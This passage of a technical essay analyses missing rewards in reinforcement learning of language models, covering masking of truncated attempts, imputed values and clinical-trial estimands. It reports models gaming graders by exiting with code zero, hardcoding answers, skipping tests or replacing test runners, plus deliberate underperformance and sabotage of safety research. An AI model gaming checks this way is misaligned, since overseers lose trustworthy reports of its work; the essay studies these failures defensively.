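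A remark by Wang and colleagues supports this objection. They point out that nonignorable missingness becomes ignorable when the recorded state and action determine the next state and the reward. If X determines R, all attempts with the same X have the same reward, so among them the chance that a score is recorded can't depend on the reward. This happens when the final answer to a mathematics problem is checked against a key. Missing at random also holds if the transcript determines O instead, as it does with a fixed length limit, because the reward then can't help predict whether a score is recorded.

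Some transcripts determine neither the reward nor whether it goes missing. An agent that writes software may leave files or running programs on a machine, and these can affect both the final test results and whether the tests finish, even if the transcript doesn't show them. A human grader may also give different scores to the same work. But for many tasks the objection is right about the missing-at-random assumption.

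Even when rewards are missing at random, the trainer may still be unable to estimate them, because estimation also requires positivity. Missing at random means that scored attempts with the same records are a fair guide to unscored ones, and positivity means that such scored attempts exist. Suppose B now runs past the limit every time it expects to fail, and the trainer has a record of every forecast. B's 500 scored attempts contain 475 successes, and the other 500 attempts are blank. The rewards are missing at random given the forecast, but no attempt that B expected to fail has a score, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst about rewards that never appear, which would give the lower figure here.

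D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tension more generally. Recording more variables makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing from the records, but it also makes it easier to predict which group a case belongs to, which makes overlap less likely. They prove that strict overlap limits the total information that separates the two groups, and that this limit doesn't rise with the number of variables, so as the number grows, the average new variable can add almost nothing. For strict overlap to hold, a transcript with thousands of words would have to be very weak evidence of whether the attempt got a score.

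They also show that if strict overlap holds with distance η, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η, which gives the trainer a practical check. Suppose a classifier reads B's transcripts and predicts whether each attempt got a score with 99% accuracy, making 10 errors in 1,000 attempts. Among attempts with at least a 10% chance of a score, even the best classifier makes at least one error for every nine blanks. At most 90 of B's 400 blanks can therefore come from these attempts, and at least 310 must come from attempts with less than a 10% chance of a score. When a token limit causes the blanks, a program that counts tokens can classify every attempt correctly.

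So when a fixed rule causes the blanks, the objection mostly replaces a failure of missing at random with a failure of positivity. The objection works better when chance also affects which rewards go missing. In the example with short and long tasks, some attempts of each kind still get scores, and the trainer can tell from the records which kind each one is. The objection also works when the trainer can score the stored transcript later, for example after repairing a crashed grader. But a transcript may determine a reward that nobody can calculate from it, for example if it contains an unfinished proof that only an expert could judge.

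D'Amour and colleagues also discuss replacing the full records with a coarser summary. The summary has to leave out details that predict whether an attempt gets a score, while keeping whatever makes the rewards missing at random. Length might be safe to leave out if long and short attempts succeed equally often once the trainer accounts for difficulty, but in B's case long attempts are mostly failures. The trainer could instead assume a particular relationship between transcripts and rewards, fit it to the scored attempts and extend it to the rest. Reward models do this when they score transcripts longer than any in their training data. If the relationship changes beyond the limit, the trainer can't detect the change from the scored attempts.

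### When only the ranking matters

A trainer may not need to know each policy's true success rate, as long as the better policy gets the higher estimate. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls missing data relatively ignorable for an estimate if leaving them out doesn't change the estimate's expected value. That estimate can be the difference between two groups' averages. In Bleile's illustration, each group loses the top 20% of its values, which makes both averages too low but leaves the difference at 4.03.

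Suppose A's scores went missing with the same probabilities as B's, 0.96 for successes and 0.24 for failures. A would have 576 scored successes and 96 scored failures, a recorded success rate of 86% against B's 80%. Both rates are far too high and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so the size of the difference is not relatively ignorable. The ranking is still correct, as it would be for any two policies with the same k, because multiplying both policies' odds by the same number can't change their order. Counting blanks as failures would also preserve the ranking, with 58% for A and 48% for B.

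Bleile tests the idea on a small grid where the agent can't see a variable called the mode. The agent learned a nearly optimal policy when the mode had no effect, with an average return of 9.79. The average return was 7.06 when one of the two modes reversed every move, so that the best action depended on the mode. This experiment hides part of the state but not the rewards. Bleile's convergence theorem for missing rewards still assumes missing at random and positivity, so relative ignorability doesn't replace either condition. The theorem for missing states also requires the agent to try every action in every observed state infinitely often, because the agent never sees the reward for an action it never tries. For example, Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that an agent that deliberately underperforms every time can never be rewarded for answering honestly.

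The ranking can fail when policies lose scores in different ways. In the original example, A gets all its scores, so its k is 1 and its recorded odds equal its true odds, 1.5 to 1. B's true odds are only 1 to 1, but its k of 4 raises its recorded odds to 4 to 1. B ranks above A whenever its k exceeds 1.5, which would happen if all its successes got scores and just over a third of its failures did not. Because k depends on the policy's own behaviour, updates that compare recorded scores can favour behaviour with a high k over behaviour that succeeds more often.

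## Leaving unscored attempts out of training

When an attempt hits a limit, many people who train language models deliberately leave it out of the training update, which they call masking or filtering. Masking was first used to fix unfair penalties. In some experiments it produces a better model, but in others the model learns to hit the limit more often.

### Why trainers mask truncated attempts

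Trainers have to limit how much a language model can write in one attempt, so a model that reasons at length about a mathematics problem may reach the limit before it gives an answer. Trainers usually penalize such an attempt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and academic partners, argues that this penalty adds noise, because sound reasoning can get the same score as a wrong answer just for being long. When the developers left these attempts out of training instead, their model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%.

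Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the idea to multi-step coding agents. Its "compact filtering" masks any attempt that reaches the maximum text length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. *DeepSWE* gives a different reason for masking than *DAPO* does. A coding agent may stumble on a correct fix early and then edit other files at random until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the random editing along with the fix. With masking, the agent earns a reward only when it deliberately submits its work.

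Here the trainer could have tested the unfinished work but chose not to use the result. The same system gives a reward of zero when the tests themselves take more than five minutes. An agent can therefore cause either a timeout that leaves its attempt unscored or one that counts as a failure.

Several published training recipes for coding agents include masking. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, part of the documentation for the software that trained DeepSWE, includes compact filtering in its instructions. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the recipe for its Nemotron 3 Super model, turns on "overlong filtering" in both software-engineering stages. In the second stage, each attempt can last up to 200 turns and an hour.

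Trainers also exclude attempts when the software around the agent breaks. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, advises flagging bad episodes and removing them before they affect the update, and fixing the software if more than 5% of episodes fail this way. If the breakdowns are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, masking these attempts only reduces the amount of data. The same can't be said of masking attempts that hit length or time limits, because the agent's behaviour affects whether it hits them.

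Whether masking a truncated attempt is right also depends on how the trainer defines R. If R is the score the model would have reached with a higher limit, it is missing, and a score of zero may be wrong. But if the model will face the same limit in use, the trainer knows that R is zero, and masking discards that information.

### What masking optimizes

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show what a trainer optimizes by counting truncated attempts as zero. For each problem, the expected reward splits into two factors:

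E[O × R] = P(O = 1) × E[R | O = 1]

The first factor is the probability of finishing, and the second is the success rate among finished attempts. Their product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for policy B and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for policy A. An agent can therefore raise its expected reward by finishing more often or by succeeding more often when it finishes.

He and colleagues saw both happen, one after the other. They trained a model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which truncated roughly 40% of its attempts at first. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because the model finished more often, while accuracy among finished attempts dropped sharply. That accuracy began to improve only afterward. The researchers tried masking to make training concentrate on the accuracy of finished attempts.

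Masking can remove the first factor entirely. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove this for a training method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic predicts the average reward for a problem, and the actor's update compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. If the trainer masks truncated attempts for both networks, the critic learns the average reward of the scored attempts only:

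V = E[R | O = 1]

To see what the actor then learns, let π(τ) be the probability that the policy produces attempt τ, and let P be the total probability of the attempts that get a score. The sums below are over scored attempts only.

E[R | O = 1] = Σ π(τ) R(τ) / P

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The quotient rule gives

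∇E[R | O = 1] = Σ ∇π(τ) R(τ) / P − V × ∇P / P

Because P is the sum of π(τ) over the scored attempts, ∇P is the sum of ∇π(τ) over the same attempts. The two terms therefore combine:

∇E[R | O = 1] = Σ ∇π(τ) (R(τ) − V) / P

Finally, ∇π(τ) equals π(τ) ∇log π(τ), which turns the sum into an average over scored attempts:

∇E[R | O = 1] = E[(R − V) ∇log π(τ) | O = 1]

The right-hand side is the average update that the actor receives when the trainer masks both networks. Training therefore raises the success rate among scored attempts, already 80% for B, but this objective does not reward finishing. A policy that finished only one attempt in a thousand would have a perfect score if it always got that attempt right.

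The proof treats a whole response as a single action, assumes that the critic is accurate, and leaves out PPO's cap on how far one update can move the policy. In practice the critic makes a new prediction after every token, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the identity need not hold at the token level. In methods that use a group average instead of a critic, the average takes the place of V if the trainer also excludes truncated attempts from that average.

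### A policy with three outcomes

An objective that doesn't reward finishing still changes the truncation rate, and a small example shows why. Suppose a policy has three possible outcomes: success, failure and no score. Each outcome has one adjustable number, called a logit, and a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. This is a softmax policy, and language models choose each token the same way.

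Let the policy start with probabilities of 0.1 for success, 0.6 for failure and 0.3 for no score. The success rate among scored attempts is V = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The gradient of this rate raises the logit for success by V(1 − V), or 0.122 per unit of step size, and lowers the logit for failure by the same amount. It doesn't change the logit for no score. But the three probabilities have to add up to 1, and failure, the most common outcome, has just become less likely. Some of the probability it loses goes to the outcome whose logit stayed where it was:

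change in P(no score) = P(no score) × [P(failure) − P(success)] × V(1 − V) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.122 ≈ 0.018

The table gives the first-step changes per unit of step size, for this policy and for one with the probabilities of success and failure swapped.

| Starting policy and rule | Success | Failure | No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly failures, masked | +0.018 | −0.037 | +0.018 |
| Mostly failures, no score counts as zero | +0.013 | −0.014 | +0.002 |
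| Mostly successes, masked | +0.037 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Mostly successes, no score counts as zero | +0.094 | −0.014 | −0.079 |

When most attempts fail and the trainer masks unscored ones, half the probability lost by failure goes to success and half goes to no score. If the trainer instead counts unscored attempts as zero, only an eighth goes to no score. No score still gains a little because failure is twice as common, so the update lowers the logit for failure twice as much as the logit for no score. When successes outnumber failures, masking makes unscored attempts rarer, but much more slowly than counting them as zero does.

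In this example, masking favours going unscored wherever failures outnumber successes. Something similar can happen when a language model can either give an answer that is probably wrong or keep reasoning. Updates from finished attempts make the wrong answer less likely, and part of the lost probability shifts to continued reasoning, even though no update has rewarded the model for reaching the limit.

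The effect can reverse later. If training continued in small steps from the first policy in the table, the unscored share would peak at 38%, when successes became as common as failures, and then fall towards zero. The peak is higher on harder problems. A policy that started with the same 30% of unscored attempts but succeeded only once in a thousand attempts would peak at 85%. A training run may end long before the share peaks.

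Comparing failures with successes gives the right answer here because the policy can adjust each outcome separately. The agent that mixes A's manner with B's can adjust only how often it uses each. Its scored successes outnumber its scored failures by about two to one, but masking still makes blanks more common because B's manner has the higher scored success rate and produces all the blanks.

### Runs in which truncation grew

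He and colleagues compared three versions of masking on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the 8K limit and 16 attempts per problem. In all three, a truncated attempt had a reward of zero. They differed in whether that zero counted towards the group average and whether the truncated attempt got an update of its own.

| | No mask | Mask after averaging | Mask before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated attempts count in the average | Yes | Yes | No |
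| Truncated attempts get an update | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy of finished attempts | Drops sharply early on | Drops sharply early on | Rises |
| Overall accuracy | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Share of attempts truncated | Falls | Between the other two | Rises |

Masking before averaging is the group version of masking both networks in PPO. As the derivation predicts, the success rate among finished attempts rose, but the model finished less often and solved fewer problems overall. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking", meaning the model improved on what training measured without improving at the task.

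They also tested all three models with a 32K limit, where truncation is rare, and found the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so the short limit had not been hiding a benefit from masking. They suggest that the extra truncation may have cancelled any benefit by leaving fewer attempts to learn from. Their final recipe uses no mask. In the recipe's first stage, one of their models shortened its responses from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 and kept a comparable AIME score at the 32K limit.

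Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems, in batches of 512 attempts with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they masked truncated attempts for both the policy and value networks, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of attempts that were truncated approached 1 and the overall reward stayed low. In a second experiment on mathematics problems with an 8,192-token limit, the same masking again increased truncation and lowered scores.

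The programming problems were hard, and the best method in the paper scored only 14.8 out of 100 on a separate set of them. With the three-outcome policy, blanks rise most and for longest when successes are rare, which fits this result, though rewards on these problems are graded rather than simply right or wrong.

Two other groups report trouble with masking in coding. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the proportion of truncated attempts that they masked. With more masking, responses lengthened faster and settled closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the truncated attempts affected this growth about as much as masking all of them. Accuracy rose quickly, then declined. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the developers applied DeepSWE's masking rule to their own coding agent, and the reward fell continuously until training collapsed. They attribute the difference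 from DeepSWE's result to their starting model, which had already learned from many long examples, and to more complex training data.

None of these comparisons is strong evidence by itself. Zhou and colleagues ran each masking rule once per task, and their three repeated runs with different critic initializations covered only two methods, neither of which masked both networks. In their programming experiment, PPO's reward collapsed repeatedly even without masking, so a single bad run could have had another cause. The collapse in *SWE-Master* is harder to interpret, because a falling reward doesn't show whether the agent was hitting its limits more often. But He and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, using different models and training methods, both found that success rose among finished attempts while overall success fell and truncation grew. This is also the pattern we would expect from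 the derivation.

### Runs in which masking helped

The most detailed evidence for masking comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with attempts limited to 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they compared masking truncated attempts with penalising them, starting both versions from the same model.

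Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had nearly vanished at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking scored higher, with 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark. The AIME gap could be chance, because each of those averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The coding gap is larger, but it comes from only one pair of trained models.

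Liu and colleagues explain the trend by the noise that penalties introduce. Many attempts truncated at 8K would have succeeded with more room, so penalizing them teaches the model the wrong thing, but few of those truncated at 32K would have. We would expect the same trend from the two meanings of R, because the researchers tested their models with 32K tokens. An attempt that ran out at 32K had therefore failed by the test's standard, while one that ran out at 8K had not necessarily failed. This doesn't fully explain the trend, because the model trained without masking at 32K remained slightly ahead when they allowed 64K tokens at test time.

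The result at 8K conflicts with He and colleagues' finding, although both groups used models of the same size and tested them at 32K. The difficulty of the problems might explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues chose relatively simple questions for their first stage, mostly ones that a larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. If their model finished and succeeded on most of these, masking would have reduced truncation, as it does in the third row of the table for the three-outcome policy. Average response length fell during that stage from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, apparently with masking on. An experiment could test this explanation by varying the difficulty of the problems while keeping the model and the masking rule fixed.

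DeepSWE also reports favourable results, with compact filtering preventing or delaying a collapse in the reward when training a 14-billion-parameter model. In a run with filtering, the agent wrote less at each step but took more steps. Together AI regards this as a benefit, since the agent spreads its reasoning over more of the work. More steps also bring an agent closer to the step limit, so the average number of steps alone can't distinguish careful work from drift. The full recipe raised the larger, 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on a standard software benchmark from 23% to 42%, which would be hard to achieve by drifting, but the filtering may have contributed little to that gain.

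### Ways to mask without losing the incentive to finish

Zhou and colleagues propose masking truncated attempts for the actor only. The critic still learns from every attempt, so it predicts the average reward over all of them. The actor's average update then becomes

∇E[R | O = 1] + (V_scored − V_all) × ∇log P(O = 1)

where V_scored is the average reward of scored attempts and V_all is the average over all attempts. The first term is the masked objective from before. If scored attempts do better on average, the second term favours finishing. The truncated attempts get no update of their own, but their low rewards make finished attempts look better by comparison.

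In the three-outcome example with mostly failures, V_scored is 0.14 and V_all is 0.10. The difference slows the growth in unscored attempts from 0.018 to 0.014 per unit of step size, but is too small to reverse it. The second term matters more as unscored attempts accumulate. If successes are very rare, the second term outweighs the first once about 71% of attempts are unscored, and the unscored share starts to fall. When both networks are masked, the share doesn't start to fall until successes are as common as failures.

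On the programming problems, masking only for the actor gave the highest reward of the three rules and less truncation overall, but near step 160 truncation jumped and the reward dropped. The mathematics run improved at first and later collapsed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming experiment three times, and two of the runs collapsed. Their full method also changes how the critic learns from problems whose rewards vary widely, and none of its three runs collapsed. Keeping truncated attempts in the critic's training therefore removes one cause of failure, but not all of them.

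Methods that use a group average can do the same thing by masking after averaging, as in the middle version of He and colleagues' experiment. *ScienceIDE* uses this rule in the two runs described earlier, where the budget cut off fewer attempts as training went on. Its mask covers attempts that exceed the turn or response budget, but not infrastructure timeouts or grading errors. That separation is useful because an infrastructure fault may be random when a budget overrun is not. Neither run had a comparison run without the mask, so the results don't show that this rule reduced truncation.

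Li and colleagues keep the mask but apply it to fewer attempts. An attempt qualifies only if it reached the maximum length, hasn't given a wrong answer and doesn't end in repetition, which they check by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. They mask a random fraction of the qualifying attempts. Other truncated attempts get an ordinary update, so the model is still penalized for getting stuck in a loop. In their experiments, training was more stable with this conditional mask than when they masked every truncated attempt or none, and final performance was higher.

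A trainer can also penalize long attempts before they reach the limit. *DAPO* adds a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, the hard limit. A correct answer normally earns 1, so one that takes 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5. Unlike a sudden penalty at the cut-off, this lets the trainer compare finished attempts that came close to the limit with ones that didn't. When the developers added it to a recipe that already included masking and one other change, the AIME score rose from 38% to 41%. The penalty still lowers the reward for sound but long reasoning, and setting its size requires a value judgment, a problem that also arises when a trainer fills in missing scores.

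Penalizing truncation can be enough to make a model finish its responses. *PAEC* (2026) reports experiments in which a truncated response can't reliably earn a positive reward, even if its partial reasoning is useful. About a tenth of responses were truncated at first, but the share dropped quickly and stayed low. The paper describes this as an implicit pressure against very long responses. We can't tell from the truncation rate whether the model also gave up some useful reasoning.

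Raising the limit reduces the number of attempts that need a rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed baseline, the bias from masking the actor's update is at most 2Γ times the probability of truncation, where Γ is the largest possible contribution from a single attempt. The bound is 0.04Γ at 2% truncation and 0.8Γ at 40%. But longer attempts take more compute, and a truncation rate that starts low can rise during training if the mask itself makes truncation more common.

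Another remedy is to score what the model finished before the cut-off. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) studies attempts that contain several problems each. If one attempt solves two problems before the limit and another solves only one, the trainer can still compare them, even though both are truncated. The grader has to accept an incomplete transcript, and the trainer must not mask the attempt afterwards, since that would discard the comparison. When each attempt contains only one problem, the trainer has nothing to compare in a group where every attempt stops before its answer. The paper recommends logging how many groups contain attempts with different rewards, because neither the average reward nor the truncation rate shows how much the model can learn from a batch.

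### Strategy or ordinary gradient updates

Masking makes the three-outcome policy go unscored more often, even though that policy is only three numbers and can't represent a limit or a trainer. The same effect is enough to explain the growth in truncation that He, Zhou and their colleagues observed, so these experiments don't show that a model runs past the limit in order to hide its failures.

Some truncated responses also look more like malfunctions. A model can reach the limit by repeating the same passage, which is why Li and colleagues need their test for repetition. Under a complete mask, neither these loops nor truncated useful reasoning gets its own update, so updates that make a wrong answer less likely could increase the loops just as they increase the useful reasoning.

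Masking does favour more selective stalling, like B's in the forecast example. An update that maximizes the success rate among scored attempts will favour any internal signal of likely failure that also delays the answer, whether that signal is confusion or part of a plan to avoid a low score.

To tell these apart, a trainer can first change the limit without retraining the model. If the model rambles when confused, raising the limit should leave its responses about the same length and let more of them finish. If its responses lengthen to pass the new limit, mainly on problems it would fail, it is probably responding to the limit itself. This test works only if the model is given the new limit in some form, for instance in its instructions.

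## Giving unscored attempts a value

A trainer who doesn't mask an unscored attempt has to enter some number in place of its reward. If that number is v, the update uses

O × R + (1 − O) × v

Choosing v assumes that the unscored attempts would have averaged v, and the resulting average is wrong if they would not have. The choice also gives the agent an incentive to lose the score whenever R is below v, as in the grid experiments. The table shows five choices of v applied to policy B.

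| Value for a blank | Assumption about B's blanks | B's average | Gain from losing a failure's score | Gain from losing a success's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (success) | All succeeded | 0.88 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.80 (average of scored attempts) | Succeeded as often as scored attempts | 0.80 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.05 (accurate prediction) | One in 20 succeeded | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| 0 (failure) | All failed | 0.48 | 0 | −1 |
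| −1 (penalty) | All did worse than fail | 0.08 | −1 | −2 |

Only a value of 0.05 gives B's true average, but it slightly rewards the agent for hiding a failure. The highest value that doesn't reward hiding failures is 0, which makes B's average 2 points too low. A trainer may therefore want to use one value to measure a policy and another to train it.

### How each value changes the policy

The three-outcome policy from the discussion of masking shows how these incentives affect a training update. It starts with probabilities of 0.1 for success, 0.6 for failure and 0.3 for no score. The table gives the first-step changes per unit of step size.

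| Value for a blank | Success | Failure | No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.014 | −0.094 | +0.079 |
| 0.14 (average of scored attempts) | +0.013 | −0.026 | +0.013 |
| 0 | +0.013 | −0.014 | +0.002 |
| −1 | +0.011 | +0.065 | −0.076 |

The probability of success rises by about the same amount in every row. The value given to an unscored attempt mostly determines whether probability moves from failure to no score or from no score to failure. With a penalty of −1, the probability of failure rises six times as much as the probability of success, so the policy mainly learns to finish with a wrong answer.

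In the second row, the trainer gives each blank the average score of the scored attempts. A blank is then neither above nor below average, so it contributes nothing to the update. The changes are the same as when the trainer masks blanks before averaging, except that each is 30% smaller because 30% of the attempts are blank.

### Predicting the missing reward

A model can predict a different value for each missing reward, but if it learns only from B's scored attempts, it will predict too many successes. Wei and colleagues avoid this by using the next state, which the trainer records after the reward. They fill in each missing reward with the value of a "bridge function" of the state, the action and the next state, chosen so that its average among cases with the same true reward equals that reward.

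Suppose a coding agent's project still builds after 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, and the trainer logs whether it builds even when the score is missing. The bridge function is then 7/6 if the project builds and −1/2 if it doesn't. It averages 0.9 × 7/6 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 1 for successes and 0.3 × 7/6 − 0.7 × 1/2 = 0 for failures. Of B's 400 blanks, about 132 would build and 268 would not, so the filled-in values would add up to 154 − 134 = 20, the true number of successes.

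The trainer can learn the 90% and 30% from scored attempts if, among attempts with the same reward, the build result doesn't affect which ones get scored. But training can change how the build result relates to success. If the agent learns to keep the project building without solving the task, each unscored failure earns 7/6, which is more than a real success earns. A prediction that is right on average for the current policy can therefore be wrong for the next one, which makes it risky to use as a reward.

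### When a missing result counts as a pass

Grading software can count a blank as a success by default, though few trainers would choose this deliberately. A typical test program runs the agent's code and checks each result with an assertion, a statement that stops the program with an error if the result is wrong. When the program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, conventionally zero if nothing went wrong. If the grader checks only for a zero, the agent's code can pass by ending the program with exit code zero before any assertion runs. The grader then records a pass even though no test has produced a result and O should be 0.

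This was one of three exploits available in the coding environments of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The other two falsify test results instead of preventing them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told their model about the exploits, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text, and then trained it on coding tasks.

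An agent that would solve a task honestly with probability p gains 1 − p by exiting early, so the incentive is strongest on the hardest tasks. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models cheated more consistently after the team switched to harder problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. In one version, the team told the models about the exploits and asked them not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs.

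Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, pushed p close to zero. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could exit early or hardcode the expected answers. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it did one or the other on nearly 100% of attempts by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

Models can also find the exploit without hints. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on varied coding tasks without telling them about any exploits. In one environment, the tests had little in common except that each was a command that returned zero on success. The models learned to exit early and to change the test settings so that every test was skipped. They also learned to replace the programs that run the tests with dummies that always returned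 zero. This last exploit worked on every task in that environment, though Yudelson and Ivanov had thought no single exploit would.

The damage may extend beyond the coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their model also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny found broad misbehaviour too, Golechha and colleagues found it inconsistently, and Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially none. Each study mixed early exits with other exploits, so the results don't show whether rewarding missing scores alone has this effect.

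A safer grader would require evidence that the tests ran, such as a count of passed tests stored where the agent's code can't reach it, and would give zero when that evidence is missing.

### The dispute over penalties

Statisticians who study missing rewards object to penalties. Wang and colleagues point out that trainers often treat missingness as an event like hitting a wall, with a reward of −10 or −100, and that the size of the penalty can strongly affect the policy's estimated value. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and a policy succeeds on 99% of its attempts and leaves 1% unscored. Its average reward is 0.89 with a penalty of −10 and −0.01 with a penalty of −100, which ranks it below a policy that always finishes and always fails. Wang and colleagues want to estimate the policy's value "assuming the trajectories were not subject to missingness". Wei and colleagues likewise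 object that a penalty can move the estimate away from the reward the policy would have earned with nothing missing.

One argument for giving unscored attempts a value is that an agent that controls whether it gets a score should be held responsible for going unscored. If the agent doesn't submit an answer within the time limit, a user with the same limit gets no answer, and it doesn't help the user that the agent might have succeeded with more time.

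Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients stop taking a drug during a trial. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, asks them to make that choice before the trial by defining the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. It distinguishes two events that both look like dropout. Stopping the treatment is an "intercurrent event", which researchers must address when they define the estimand. Leaving the study creates missing data, which they handle in the analysis.

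The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, two of which correspond to the sides of this dispute. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a patient who stops because of side effects counts as a treatment failure. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been without the event. For B, the composite strategy gives 48%, and the hypothetical strategy gives 50% if R means the score B would have reached with more time.

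The guideline cautions against hypothetical questions whose conditions are vague or unrealistic. It says that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that they couldn't have had a good outcome. Similarly, if an agent runs out of time because it keeps repeating itself, the score it would have received with more time may be of little interest. A trainer who asks for that score also has to specify how much more time the agent would have.

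In one of their examples, Wang and colleagues treat later measurements as missing for hospital patients who die of sepsis, and correct for these patients having been sicker. But according to the guideline, measurements after death do not exist, and an average among survivors can't be the only outcome of interest if a treatment saves lives. Medical researchers haven't settled on this view, though. The systematic review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found that 19 of 24 trials with deaths estimated the effect as if the participants had not died.

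Researchers can use different strategies for different events. *Estimands for clinical endpoints in tuberculosis treatment randomized controlled trials* describes an estimand that counts most such events as part of the outcome, but uses the hypothetical strategy for patients who disappear after completing treatment. A trainer could make the same distinction. If the agent submitted its answer and the server then failed, the trainer should estimate the score the answer would have received. If the agent never submitted an answer, the trainer can count a failure. An answer that crashes the grader needs a separate rule, because the agent finished the task but also caused the score to go missing.

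The statisticians are right that a penalty of −10 has no meaning as a success rate. An unscored attempt can still count as zero if the same limit will apply when the agent is used. Penalties can also be used in training, as long as the trainer doesn't report the penalised average as the policy's performance.

### Why silence can reveal the worst

Economists have studied when a missing report should count as bad news. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. Suppose the possible qualities are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, equally common, and buyers value a silent seller's goods at the average quality of all silent sellers. If everyone is silent, that average is 50, so sellers at 75 and 100 do better by revealing. The average among the rest is then 25, so the seller at 50 reveals too.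 That lowers the average to 12.5, so the seller at 25 also reveals. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain by revealing, so buyers can treat silence as a quality of 0.

The argument requires that revealing quality costs nothing, that buyers can verify it, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and could reveal it. This last condition often fails in training, because some scores go missing by accident.

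Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 20 at each of the five quality levels, and a random fault loses one score in five. The 20 lost scores average 50. If the agent also hides its remaining 0s and 25s, there are 52 blanks with an average of about 27. Hiding a 25 then gains the agent about 2 points and hiding a 50 loses it about 23, so it continues to hide only its 0s and 25s. An attempt worth 100 that lost its score to the fault receives only about 27.

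A trainer can announce in advance a value v for unscored attempts, instead of inferring what a missing score implies. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study this kind of commitment for decisions such as college admissions and loans. They call a decision rule truthful if leaving out information never improves an applicant's result. For a single reward R, a truthful rule can't set v above the lowest possible R. If R is 0 or 1, the highest v that gives the agent no reason to hide a score is therefore 0.

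If applicants leave information out only to hide it, the decision-maker can reject everyone who leaves something out. Otherwise, a truthful rule is less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a college sees scores from two tests, the SAT and the ACT, and wants to admit applicants who took only the ACT and did well. But then applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score could get in by hiding their SAT score. The most accurate rule that takes hiding into account rejects both groups.

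Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer three ways to build a truthful rule.

- MINCUT considers every combination of reported information and finds the most accurate division into accepted and rejected combinations in which hiding something never turns a rejection into an acceptance.
- Hill-climbing trains several simpler classifiers, each of which rejects anyone who lacks the information it needs, and accepts an applicant if any of them does.
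- Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) gives each piece of information a score of zero or more, so that leaving one out can only lower the total.

They tested these methods on four sets of credit applications, after deleting 20% of the values at random to represent unintentional gaps. For comparison, they trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same data, with each gap filled by an average or the most common value. The table shows accuracy with all the available information, after sorting numerical values into categories. Accepted and rejected applicants were equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time.

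| Data from | Ordinary fill-in, nobody hides information | Ordinary fill-in, applicants hide information | IC-LR, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

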